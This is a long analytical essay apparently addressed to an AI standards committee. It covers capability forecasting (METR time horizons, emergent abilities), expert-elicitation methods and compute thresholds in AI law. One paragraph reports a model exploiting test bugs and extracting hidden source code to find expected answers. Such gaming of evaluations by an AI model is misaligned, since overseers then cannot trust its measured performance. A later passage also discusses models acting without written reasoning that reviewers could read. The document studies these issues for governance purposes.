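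The zero on this scale is arbitrary, so a committee can project how many points models will gain per year, but not how many times more capable they will become. For example, a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. A single number also hides uneven progress, since a model that improves at maths but not at reading forms can still score higher.

Epoch found that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after about April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same distortion could affect both measures. Both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which developers can also train on.

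### Three years at three growth rates

When METR (2026) released its current task suite in January, it reported three doubling times for the time horizon of leading models: 88.6 days for models since 2024, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 196.5 days for models since 2019. The last figure uses values from the older suite for models before 2023. The table applies each rate to periods that matter to a standards committee, including the eight years that can pass between an ISO proposal and the first review.

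| Period | Doubling in 88.6 days | Doubling in 130.8 days | Doubling in 196.5 days | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | × 4.2 | × 2.6 | × 1.9 | 2.2 |
| One year | × 17 | × 6.9 | × 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Three years (1,095 days) | × 5,250 | × 330 | × 48 | 110 |
| Eight years | × 8.5 billion | × 5.3 million | × 30,000 | 280,000 |

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes in the same release. After three years of growth at the slowest rate, it would reach about 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. At the middle rate it would reach ten and a half working months, and at the fastest rate 14 working years. All three projections come from one dataset, but a committee would write very different standards for each.

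There is a reasonable argument for each window. The longest covers the most models, but it goes back to GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph. The shortest reflects current development methods but rests on few models. Even after choosing a window, the committee would face a wide range of possible growth. METR's 95% confidence interval for the middle rate runs from 107 to 161 days per doubling, which implies 110-fold to 1,200-fold growth over three years.

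This choice has already led forecasters to underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added some in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

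Mistakes about the current time horizon matter less. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. But if today's figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date at which models reach a given horizon shifts by only one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

### Where the measurements give out

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

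METR's March analysis shows that the 12-hour figure is sensitive to small changes in the data. It falls to about 7 hours if METR leaves out the few publicly available tasks, and to 9 hours if METR counts the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The second change lowers the horizon, even though it improves the model's performance, because the fitted curve can then drop more steeply.

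Cheating by models adds a larger uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any earlier public model run on the same agent harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. At the middle growth rate, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 20 months of progress.

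Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. This may explain some of the fast growth in METR's two shorter windows, but it cannot explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

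METR has since revised its tests and published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

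### Real work and unreleased models

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about jobs because they involve no other people, seldom penalise mistakes, and leave little room for judgment. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and unrepresentative. METR concedes much of the criticism about tasks, and reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The work of a benefits agent that clicks through an old case-management system may be closer to visual computer use than to programming.

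OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, in the company's own research, agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far lower than a benchmark horizon of 11 hours would suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

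A rough calculation suggests that growth depends on the success rate chosen. If three and six hours represent OpenAI's two bands, METR's curve puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two data points for each month are too few for a firm estimate, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. Still, Naam and the people he criticises could both be right about different levels of reliability. A committee concerned with benefit decisions should care more about the higher level.

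Public trends also leave out models that developers have not released. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump and no lasting change in pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little chance to check the finding.

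### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A committee may care less about average capability than about one specific ability, such as breaking into a computer network without help. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict when such an ability will appear. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored near zero on arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

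Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the task score. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities recorded in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

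Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the jump in performance appear earlier. In some cases, the researchers could predict the jump from models trained with a quarter of the compute.

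For a safety standard, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an intruder who completes nine of ten steps may get nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful, since testers can measure success at each step while the overall score is close to zero. But they can do this only for an ability that somebody has already thought of and broken down into steps.

Some researchers have tried to use the scores of earlier models to predict how well agents will perform. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that a few underlying factors explain most benchmark scores, and that simpler tests could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) took on the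 harder task of forecasting future models. It predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a few points too high. That forecast covered less than a year and a single well-studied benchmark, and a three-year forecast for benefits agents would be much harder.

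### Reasoning models as a test case

A trend line fitted to past models already includes the effect of past inventions. It can stay accurate through a new one if inventions keep arriving at about the same rate and bring similar gains. Reasoning models, which reached the market in late 2024, are a partial test of this. Developers train them to work through long intermediate steps, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This changed training and use more than network design, but few recent changes have mattered as much.

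The table starts from GPT-4, which could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and applies METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days. The measured values come from Timothy Lee.

| Model | Release | Projected horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | December 2024 | 37 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.8 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

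The projection for o1 is almost exact, but this overstates the method's accuracy because METR fitted the long-run rate partly to o1 and later models. After o1, the projections are increasingly too low. The first model to use the new technique was close to the trend, but growth was faster in the following year.

It is unclear how long the faster growth will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the computing budget but cannot once it takes up a sizeable share. This explanation may be right even if the date is wrong, particularly if METR's findings at Anthropic hold up.

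A committee in 2023 also could not have used a projection of the time horizon to predict how models would improve. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, the committee would not have known to test models at several settings of reasoning effort, or to ask whether reviewers could read the intermediate steps.

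At least one forecast based on measured trends has already proved too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers measured how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. Their median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Models could therefore do such tasks without written reasoning more than a year earlier than predicted, which leaves less time to revise any standard that relies on people reading an agent's reasoning.

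### A range and a date to look again

A trend is more useful to a committee for estimating when models might reach a given level than for estimating what level they will reach in three years. Suppose the committee decides that its human-review requirements would be too weak for models with a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that level would take about five doublings from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. At METR's three rates, models would get there in February 2027, September 2027 or July 2028. These dates span about a year and a half, which a drafting schedule can accommodate, whereas the same rates give three-year capability forecasts that differ a hundredfold.

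That range is too narrow to be a guarantee. It assumes that progress will stay between the fastest and slowest rates fitted so far, and it applies only to software tasks at 50% reliability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends arrangements that would still work if progress slowed, continued at its present rate or sped up substantially. The committee could check that its requirements would still make sense if the level were reached well before February 2027 or not until the 2030s.

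The same figures can help the committee decide when to measure again. The ratio between METR's fastest and slowest projections doubles about every 161 days. If the committee can accept a tenfold difference, it should measure again within 18 months. If it can accept only a fourfold difference, it should do so within 11 months. Xavier suggests reviewing every three or six months, which would keep the ratio close to two. The committee should measure sooner if a new training method appears, because the growth rate used to choose the date might no longer hold.

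## What expert panels, warning signs and scenarios add

A fitted trend gives the committee a range of dates for software tasks. It doesn't help much in deciding which abilities of a benefits agent need a test, or in guessing what fraudsters will try once they have similar agents. Drafters have to ask people about these questions, and researchers have developed several procedures for doing so that work better than a meeting where the most senior person speaks first.

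### Asking a panel in rounds

The Delphi method is a survey in repeated rounds. Experts answer anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and each expert can then revise or defend their own. Anonymity stops a famous professor or a large company from swaying the others, and the feedback lets people change their minds without embarrassment. A classical Delphi is meant to produce a shared forecast, while a policy Delphi is meant to bring out the main positions on questions with no single right answer, and the reasons behind them.

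For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi on the future of European AI governance. They tested their questions at a workshop in Brussels, invited 203 people in April 2024, and received answers from 29 (14%). Twenty-two people answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most worked for universities, think tanks or EU institutions. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

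Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5. The researchers called consensus high if more than 80% of the ratings fell on two neighbouring values, such as "likely" and "very likely", medium if more than 70% did, and low if more than 60% did. On whether AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, 81% chose "likely" or "very likely". This counted as high consensus, but there were so few respondents that one different answer would have lowered it to medium.

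In the question most relevant to a drafter, eighteen people rated six factors for keeping EU regulation of AI flexible enough for new developments. The highest possible total was 90. Resources for enforcement scored 80, and updating the rules through implementing and delegated acts, which the Commission can adopt without a whole new law, scored 71. A technology-neutral definition of AI and the risk-based approach scored 65 each, standardisation with industry 64, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) 61. The last four totals are too close to rank confidently, but the panel clearly trusted well-resourced authorities more than clever drafting. Ojanen and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

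The panel had mixed views on standards. Four-fifths rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. But cooperation on ISO/IEC standards scored highest among the forums for global cooperation, one point ahead of international agreements. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may have increased the panel's confidence in formal regulation.

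The panel was also divided over whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would hold up as general-purpose systems became more capable. Of the respondents, 34% thought this likely, 24% thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral. In written comments that help explain the split, one respondent criticised the Act's definitions as too broad, while others saw that breadth as flexibility. A committee could use such disagreements to find the clauses that need an example or a test.

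Unlike in an ordinary Delphi, nobody in the study revised an earlier answer, because the organisers let new people join the second round, asked new questions, and described the first round's results only in general terms. This suited their aim of gathering as many perspectives as possible, but it leaves open whether the disagreements would have survived an exchange of arguments. *Standardising the Internet of Things*, a smaller Delphi that kept the feedback, is a better model for a standards committee. Twenty experts answered its first round. The organisers then repeated the questions that had divided them most and attached the earlier results, and 17 experts answered the second round.

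In *Identification of future fields of standardisation*, Goluchowicz and Blind (2011) asked where people will need standards next, a question closer to a committee's own work. They looked for promising topics in indicators of scientific and technical activity, such as patent applications and publications, and used the same databases to find the experts behind the work. They then asked those experts, in a Delphi survey, which standards their field would need. Blind and Goluchowicz (2008) describe an early version of this method for nanotechnology and hoped that using it would also encourage researchers to take part in standardisation.

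They developed the method for DIN, the German standards institute. Their companion paper, *Identifying future fields of standardisation* (2011), reports that formal standards bodies had made no systematic efforts of this kind before. Ho (2015), in *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation*, still found only a few academic works on foresight for standards, although several industries had drawn up roadmaps of the standards they expected to need.

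Goluchowicz and Blind's method of finding experts may be more useful for AI than their survey. A search of patents and papers could identify people at the AI developers that are largely absent from formal standards bodies. It would miss some of them, since AI companies keep much of their most advanced work unpublished. The results would also be useful mainly at the proposal stage, since they would not help a committee decide how many errors to allow.

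### Forecasts that can be scored

A rating of "likely" is hard to prove wrong. Forecasting panels avoid this by asking for a number and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked in 2026 what the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

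The model was still 9% short of the forecast on that date, so the experts had not yet been proved wrong, but almost eight months of the year remained. At the slowest of METR's three growth rates, a doubling every 196.5 days, the gap would close in less than four weeks, and the horizon would reach about seven hours by 31 December, more than double the median forecast. This calculation could overstate the experts' error, because METR fitted those rates to horizons at 50% reliability, and OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that performance at 80% reliability may improve more slowly.

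On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too high. A committee therefore can't correct for expert caution by moving every forecast date earlier.

A forecast can depend more on how the question defines AI than on the forecaster's skill. Metaculus defines weakly general AI by a fixed set of tests that one system has to pass. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. Neither forecast helps to draft a standard for benefits agents. The committee would do better to write its own question, such as whether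 any agent on sale in Europe before January 2029 will decide 5,000 past claims with fewer than five errors.

Forecasters usually answer such a question with a probability, p, and the Brier score then measures how far off they were:

score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives the claims agent a 20% chance of success scores 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. It is almost impossible to tell who forecasts well from a single question, because a careless guess can be right. The committee would need dozens of questions whose answers arrive while it is still drafting.

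Public forecasts can also show how extreme an imagined future is. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios for advanced AI and estimated AI's score in each on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, CFG's fastest scenario, Take-off, had a score of 1.21, which was also the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus. On this measure, Take-off's first year was therefore no more extreme than what the typical forecaster on the site expected.

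### Mapping what has to come first

Surveys that ask experts when advances will happen show how much they disagree, but not why, or what evidence would change their minds. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) makes this criticism and proposes using expert knowledge to identify "canaries", advances that signal a more serious one may follow. The name comes from the birds that warned miners of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone first published the method in 2021.

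The organisers begin with an event they fear and ask experts which advances it would require. They should ask each expert about what they know from daily work. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of current methods better than they can predict when human-level AI will arrive, and the organisers can turn each limit into a milestone. For election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest interviewing managers of online political campaigns, who know what still limits them. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts then look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks, which are milestones that every route to the event passes through.

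Suppose the committee is worried that one agent could claim benefits for hundreds of invented people without human help. A group of fraud investigators, bank staff and engineers might produce this hypothetical map:

| Milestone | Leads to |
|---|---|
| A. Keep an invented person's details consistent for weeks | B, C, D |
| B. Produce supporting documents that agree with each other | E |
| C. Answer an official's questions in a live call | E |
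| D. Learn from rejected claims what staff look for | The feared event |
| E. Open a bank account in the invented name | The feared event |

A is a canary because it has three outgoing arrows and the others have one each. E is a canary because the office pays only into bank accounts, so every false claim needs a bank account. Developers improve memory for all kinds of products, so progress on A would come early but would often be a false alarm. Progress on E would be much stronger evidence of danger, but might leave only months to respond. The committee could begin drafting when it sees A and prepare to finish quickly if it sees E.

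The map also depends on who helps draw it. An engineer might accept E as a bottleneck, but an investigator would point out that criminals can pay real people to lend their accounts. That adds a route around E, so the committee would have to watch for another sign, such as many unrelated claims that lead to the same few accounts.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew a larger map for AI that performs economically relevant tasks as well as an average adult. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, and they call the result far from definitive. One of their canaries was a system's ability to form abstract, separate representations of its inputs, which they thought underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning, among other skills. Language models have since become very good at both, but no agreed test had detected such representations beforehand, so either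 the arrows were wrong or nobody was measuring the milestone. The fraud map would have the same weakness unless the committee chose a test for each row.

Cremer and Whittlestone argue that it is better to watch a few false canaries than to miss a real one, and that even an uncertain map is better than each expert's private guess. They acknowledge that a map may also help the people working towards the event, so a committee shouldn't publish its fraud map in full. The method also assumes that some time passes between a canary and the event it warns of, but there may be hardly any when one new training technique improves many abilities at once. They describe the method as a prototype that others still need to test in practice.

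### Testing a draft against several futures

Scenarios are detailed accounts of different possible futures. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that strategic foresight is meant to widen the range of developments a government considers, not to predict the future correctly. One of its uses is to stress-test existing or proposed rules. This is the most direct use for a drafter, who can check whether a particular clause would still work in a given scenario without having to predict whether that scenario will happen.

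To build its scenarios, CFG's team listed 25 factors that could affect high-stakes decisions about AI, kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other, and defined each as a yes-or-no question. For "economically useful agents", for example, the question was whether agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks that have more than five steps and are common in low-paid to average-paid jobs. The answers can be combined in 2⁹, or 512, ways. The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts then criticised the drafts.

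A single judgment at the discarding stage can remove a large share of the possibilities. CFG decided, for instance, that an arms race between the United States and China would not happen without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which removed a quarter of the combinations (128 of 512). The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did not consider these futures unlikely, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the number of scenarios with misuse does not show how likely misuse is, and CFG deliberately gave no likelihoods.

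A committee can run a small version of this exercise in an afternoon. For example, its draft might require a benefits office to report any serious fault in its agent to the developer of the underlying model, who must correct it. The committee could borrow two of CFG's questions, whether economically useful agents exist and whether the strongest models have open weights. If useful agents do not exist, the requirement does little harm. If they exist and developers keep control of the weights, the requirement works. If the weights are open, the developer can publish a correction but can't force anyone to install it, and the office may have altered its copy so much that the correction no longer fits. The committee can see, without estimating how likely open weights are, that the draft also needs a clause requiring the office to be able to stop the agent without the developer's help and return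 claims to staff.

One weakness of the afternoon version, compared with CFG's process, is that a committee that writes both the scenarios and the clauses is likely to imagine scenarios in which its clauses still work. CFG's experts changed the storylines as well as the details. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and after criticism it added an ending in which rivalry stays tense for years without war.

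### Scanning a whole field

Scenarios start from factors that somebody has already noticed. Horizon scanning is an earlier step, a systematic search for technologies and trends that could matter later. *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* (Joinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan for CRANE, a British research network on cybersecurity. Two researchers collected over 80 technologies from sources such as industry forecasts, government reports and patent analyses, and the team reduced the list to 63. In a first Delphi round, 44 people ranked these within groups by their likely effect on cybersecurity over ten years. In the second round, 26 people scored 32 technologies on how much new research each needed and how easily attackers could exploit it. Groups of 21 and 19 people then explored the consequences in workshops. The final report focuses on 26 technologies.

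AI agents and AI-written software scored high on both questions, so the scan identified changes that matter to the benefits office. Its dates are less helpful, as it puts mainstream adoption of both at 2030–2035. The team drafted these dates with AI tools and then edited them. When the report appeared in June 2026, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on software tasks at 12 hours. Adoption can lag behind capability by years, so the dates may prove right, but a committee that took 2030 as the start of the risk would begin work too late.

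Joinson and colleagues acknowledge that repeated cuts may have removed technologies with unexpected effects, and that the workshop participants' interests influenced which ones were discussed in detail. Thinking five to ten years ahead also led participants to focus on broad social effects instead of specific uses, so the team had to do more work to turn the results into research questions. To match themes with research gaps, the team had the AI model Claude act as two coders, and a researcher checked the results. The two coders' ratings agreed almost perfectly, but this is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people would be, because the same model played both roles and was likely to make the same mistakes in each.

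A scan is out of date soon after it ends, so some organisations have proposed permanent monitoring. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI harms in the international press. Perset and colleagues warn that its reliance on news makes the data incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. This gap is serious for a benefits office, because newspapers rarely cover a single wrongly rejected claim. For organisations that want to build their own monitoring, the World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (2026) recommends six activities, including sensing outside changes, modelling them, assessing readiness and installing early warnings. The checklist is useful, but each organisation still has to decide which signs to watch.

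*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) proposes an observatory that would run an annual international survey of how people in the nuclear sector use AI, interview some of them, and publish the results on a public website. It would also hold workshops with AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public, and might have a confidential review board to summarise uses that companies cannot disclose. An observatory is needed partly because design decisions last so long. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, engineers settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both contributed to the severity of the accident decades later.

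Verma and Williams want to record what staff already do, including informal uses such as summarising technical reports with a chatbot. This addresses a weakness that the other methods share, since panels and scenarios deal with what might happen. In benefits administration, a similar survey could ask each office what share of decisions a person reviews and which tools its agent can use. Within two or three years, a committee would have figures for the changes that increased uncaught errors in the earlier example. Offices might be slow to admit that nobody checks most decisions, though, so the survey would probably need to be confidential too.

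### What a drafter gets for the effort

The methods differ in what they produce and vary widely in cost. The last column of the table lists effects that the methods' organisers or proponents have reported.

| Method | What the drafter gets | Effort in the case described | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Delphi, Ojanen and colleagues | Ranked priorities and a list of disputes | 29 people, two surveys in 2024, publication in December 2025 | No change to a standard |
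| Delphi for standards, Goluchowicz and Blind | Topics for new standards | Analysis of patents and papers, then an online survey | Method developed for DIN; no clear evidence of a changed standard |
| Forecasting panel | A probability or a date | Many precise questions and a wait for the answers | No change to a standard |
| Canary map, Cremer and Whittlestone | A list of signs to watch | Interviews and workshops, sometimes as much work as a research project | Still a prototype |
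| Scenarios, CFG | A stress test | 20 outside experts and eight months | No change to a standard |
| Horizon scan, Joinson and colleagues | A shortlist of technologies | About nine months, with two surveys and two workshops | Helped shape a call for research funding |
| Observatory, Verma and Williams | Regular data on actual use | A survey every year and permanent staff | Proposed in 2025 |

None of the panels, maps or scenarios discussed here clearly changed the text of an AI standard. The funding call comes closest to a practical result, but a funder can act on a list of promising topics, while a standards committee has to agree on wording that an auditor can apply. Some influence could also go unrecorded, because a committee member who has read a scenario may argue differently without mentioning it. Committees could make this influence easier to study by recording which forecast or warning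 sign led to which clause.

For the benefits standard, the useful combination that takes the least effort is probably a canary map at the proposal stage and, later, a short Delphi survey on the arrows the group disagreed about. Ojanen and colleagues kept their first survey open for three weeks. Two rounds of that length, with two weeks between them to prepare feedback, would take eight weeks and fit within ISO's twelve-week enquiry.

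## Compute thresholds and why they go out of date

For AI models, legislators have preferred a number that developers can check themselves over a Delphi survey, which takes weeks and ends in a judgment. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under stricter rules. It is easy to apply, but it goes out of date faster than most other parts of a law because developers keep changing how much capability they get from the same compute.

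### The case for counting compute

The argument for compute thresholds has three premises: more training compute makes a model more capable, a more capable model poses more risk, and developers know a model's training compute before they release it. If all three are true, regulators can identify the models most likely to be dangerous early enough to test them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends each premise in detail. For the first, Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, the regular relationship measured between a model's training compute and its loss. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on tasks. For the second, they argue that a more capable model is more useful to a malicious user, and that people also use it more widely and rely on it more, so a failure does more damage. The third premise follows from cost. A large training run costs millions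 of dollars, so developers plan its size carefully before they start.

Compute also has practical advantages over other measures. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design. A developer can deliberately score badly on a benchmark without weakening its model much, but cutting compute to stay below a threshold generally produces a weaker model. Small developers mostly stay out of scope because they cannot afford enough compute to reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and about $70 million at 10²⁶.

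### Three laws and two numbers

The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, six operations per parameter for each token, gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

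The EU's threshold is still 10²⁵ in the AI Act as amended up to 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses 10²⁶ (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). South Korea also uses 10²⁶, according to Eichen.

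| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | A capable model below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | The Commission can designate it |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Outside the law |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more | The system must also be state of the art and able to affect life, safety or rights widely | Outside this part of the law |

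The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption that can wrongly include or exclude a system. California uses its threshold to determine which systems the law covers. South Korea requires all three conditions, so an older system can cease to be covered once it is no longer state of the art, even though its training compute has not changed. But a system trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not covered, however capable it is.

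### Less compute for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for example with better network designs or cleaner data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a little under a threefold improvement per year, with a plausible range from just under twofold to just over fivefold. If efficiency improves g-fold every year, a capability that first took C₀ will take C after t years:

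C = C₀ / gᵗ

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

The sixfold column is a fast case, slightly outside Epoch's range, in which the compute needed for the capability falls below 10²³ FLOP within three years. According to Digital Magazin, the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. A model as capable as the ones that worried legislators could then avoid both the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models and the extra ones for systemic risk. Both columns assume steady progress on an average task, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

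With distillation, a developer can make a model that needs less compute without waiting for general progress. The developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate answers written by a large one, the teacher. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) lists distillation alongside better algorithms as a reason compute thresholds may become obsolete. Suppose a company uses the Llama model above to write a trillion tokens and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing the tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student about 2 × 10²³. Even counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the AI Act's recitals do, the total is only about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher overall,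 but it may do at least as well on the task the company chose the answers for.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to which models are stronger. In September 2025, Epoch concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by putting extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model than by training a bigger one. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the trend toward more training compute seems to have paused rather than ended. None of the three thresholds counts the inference compute that customers add later.

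### From capability to risk

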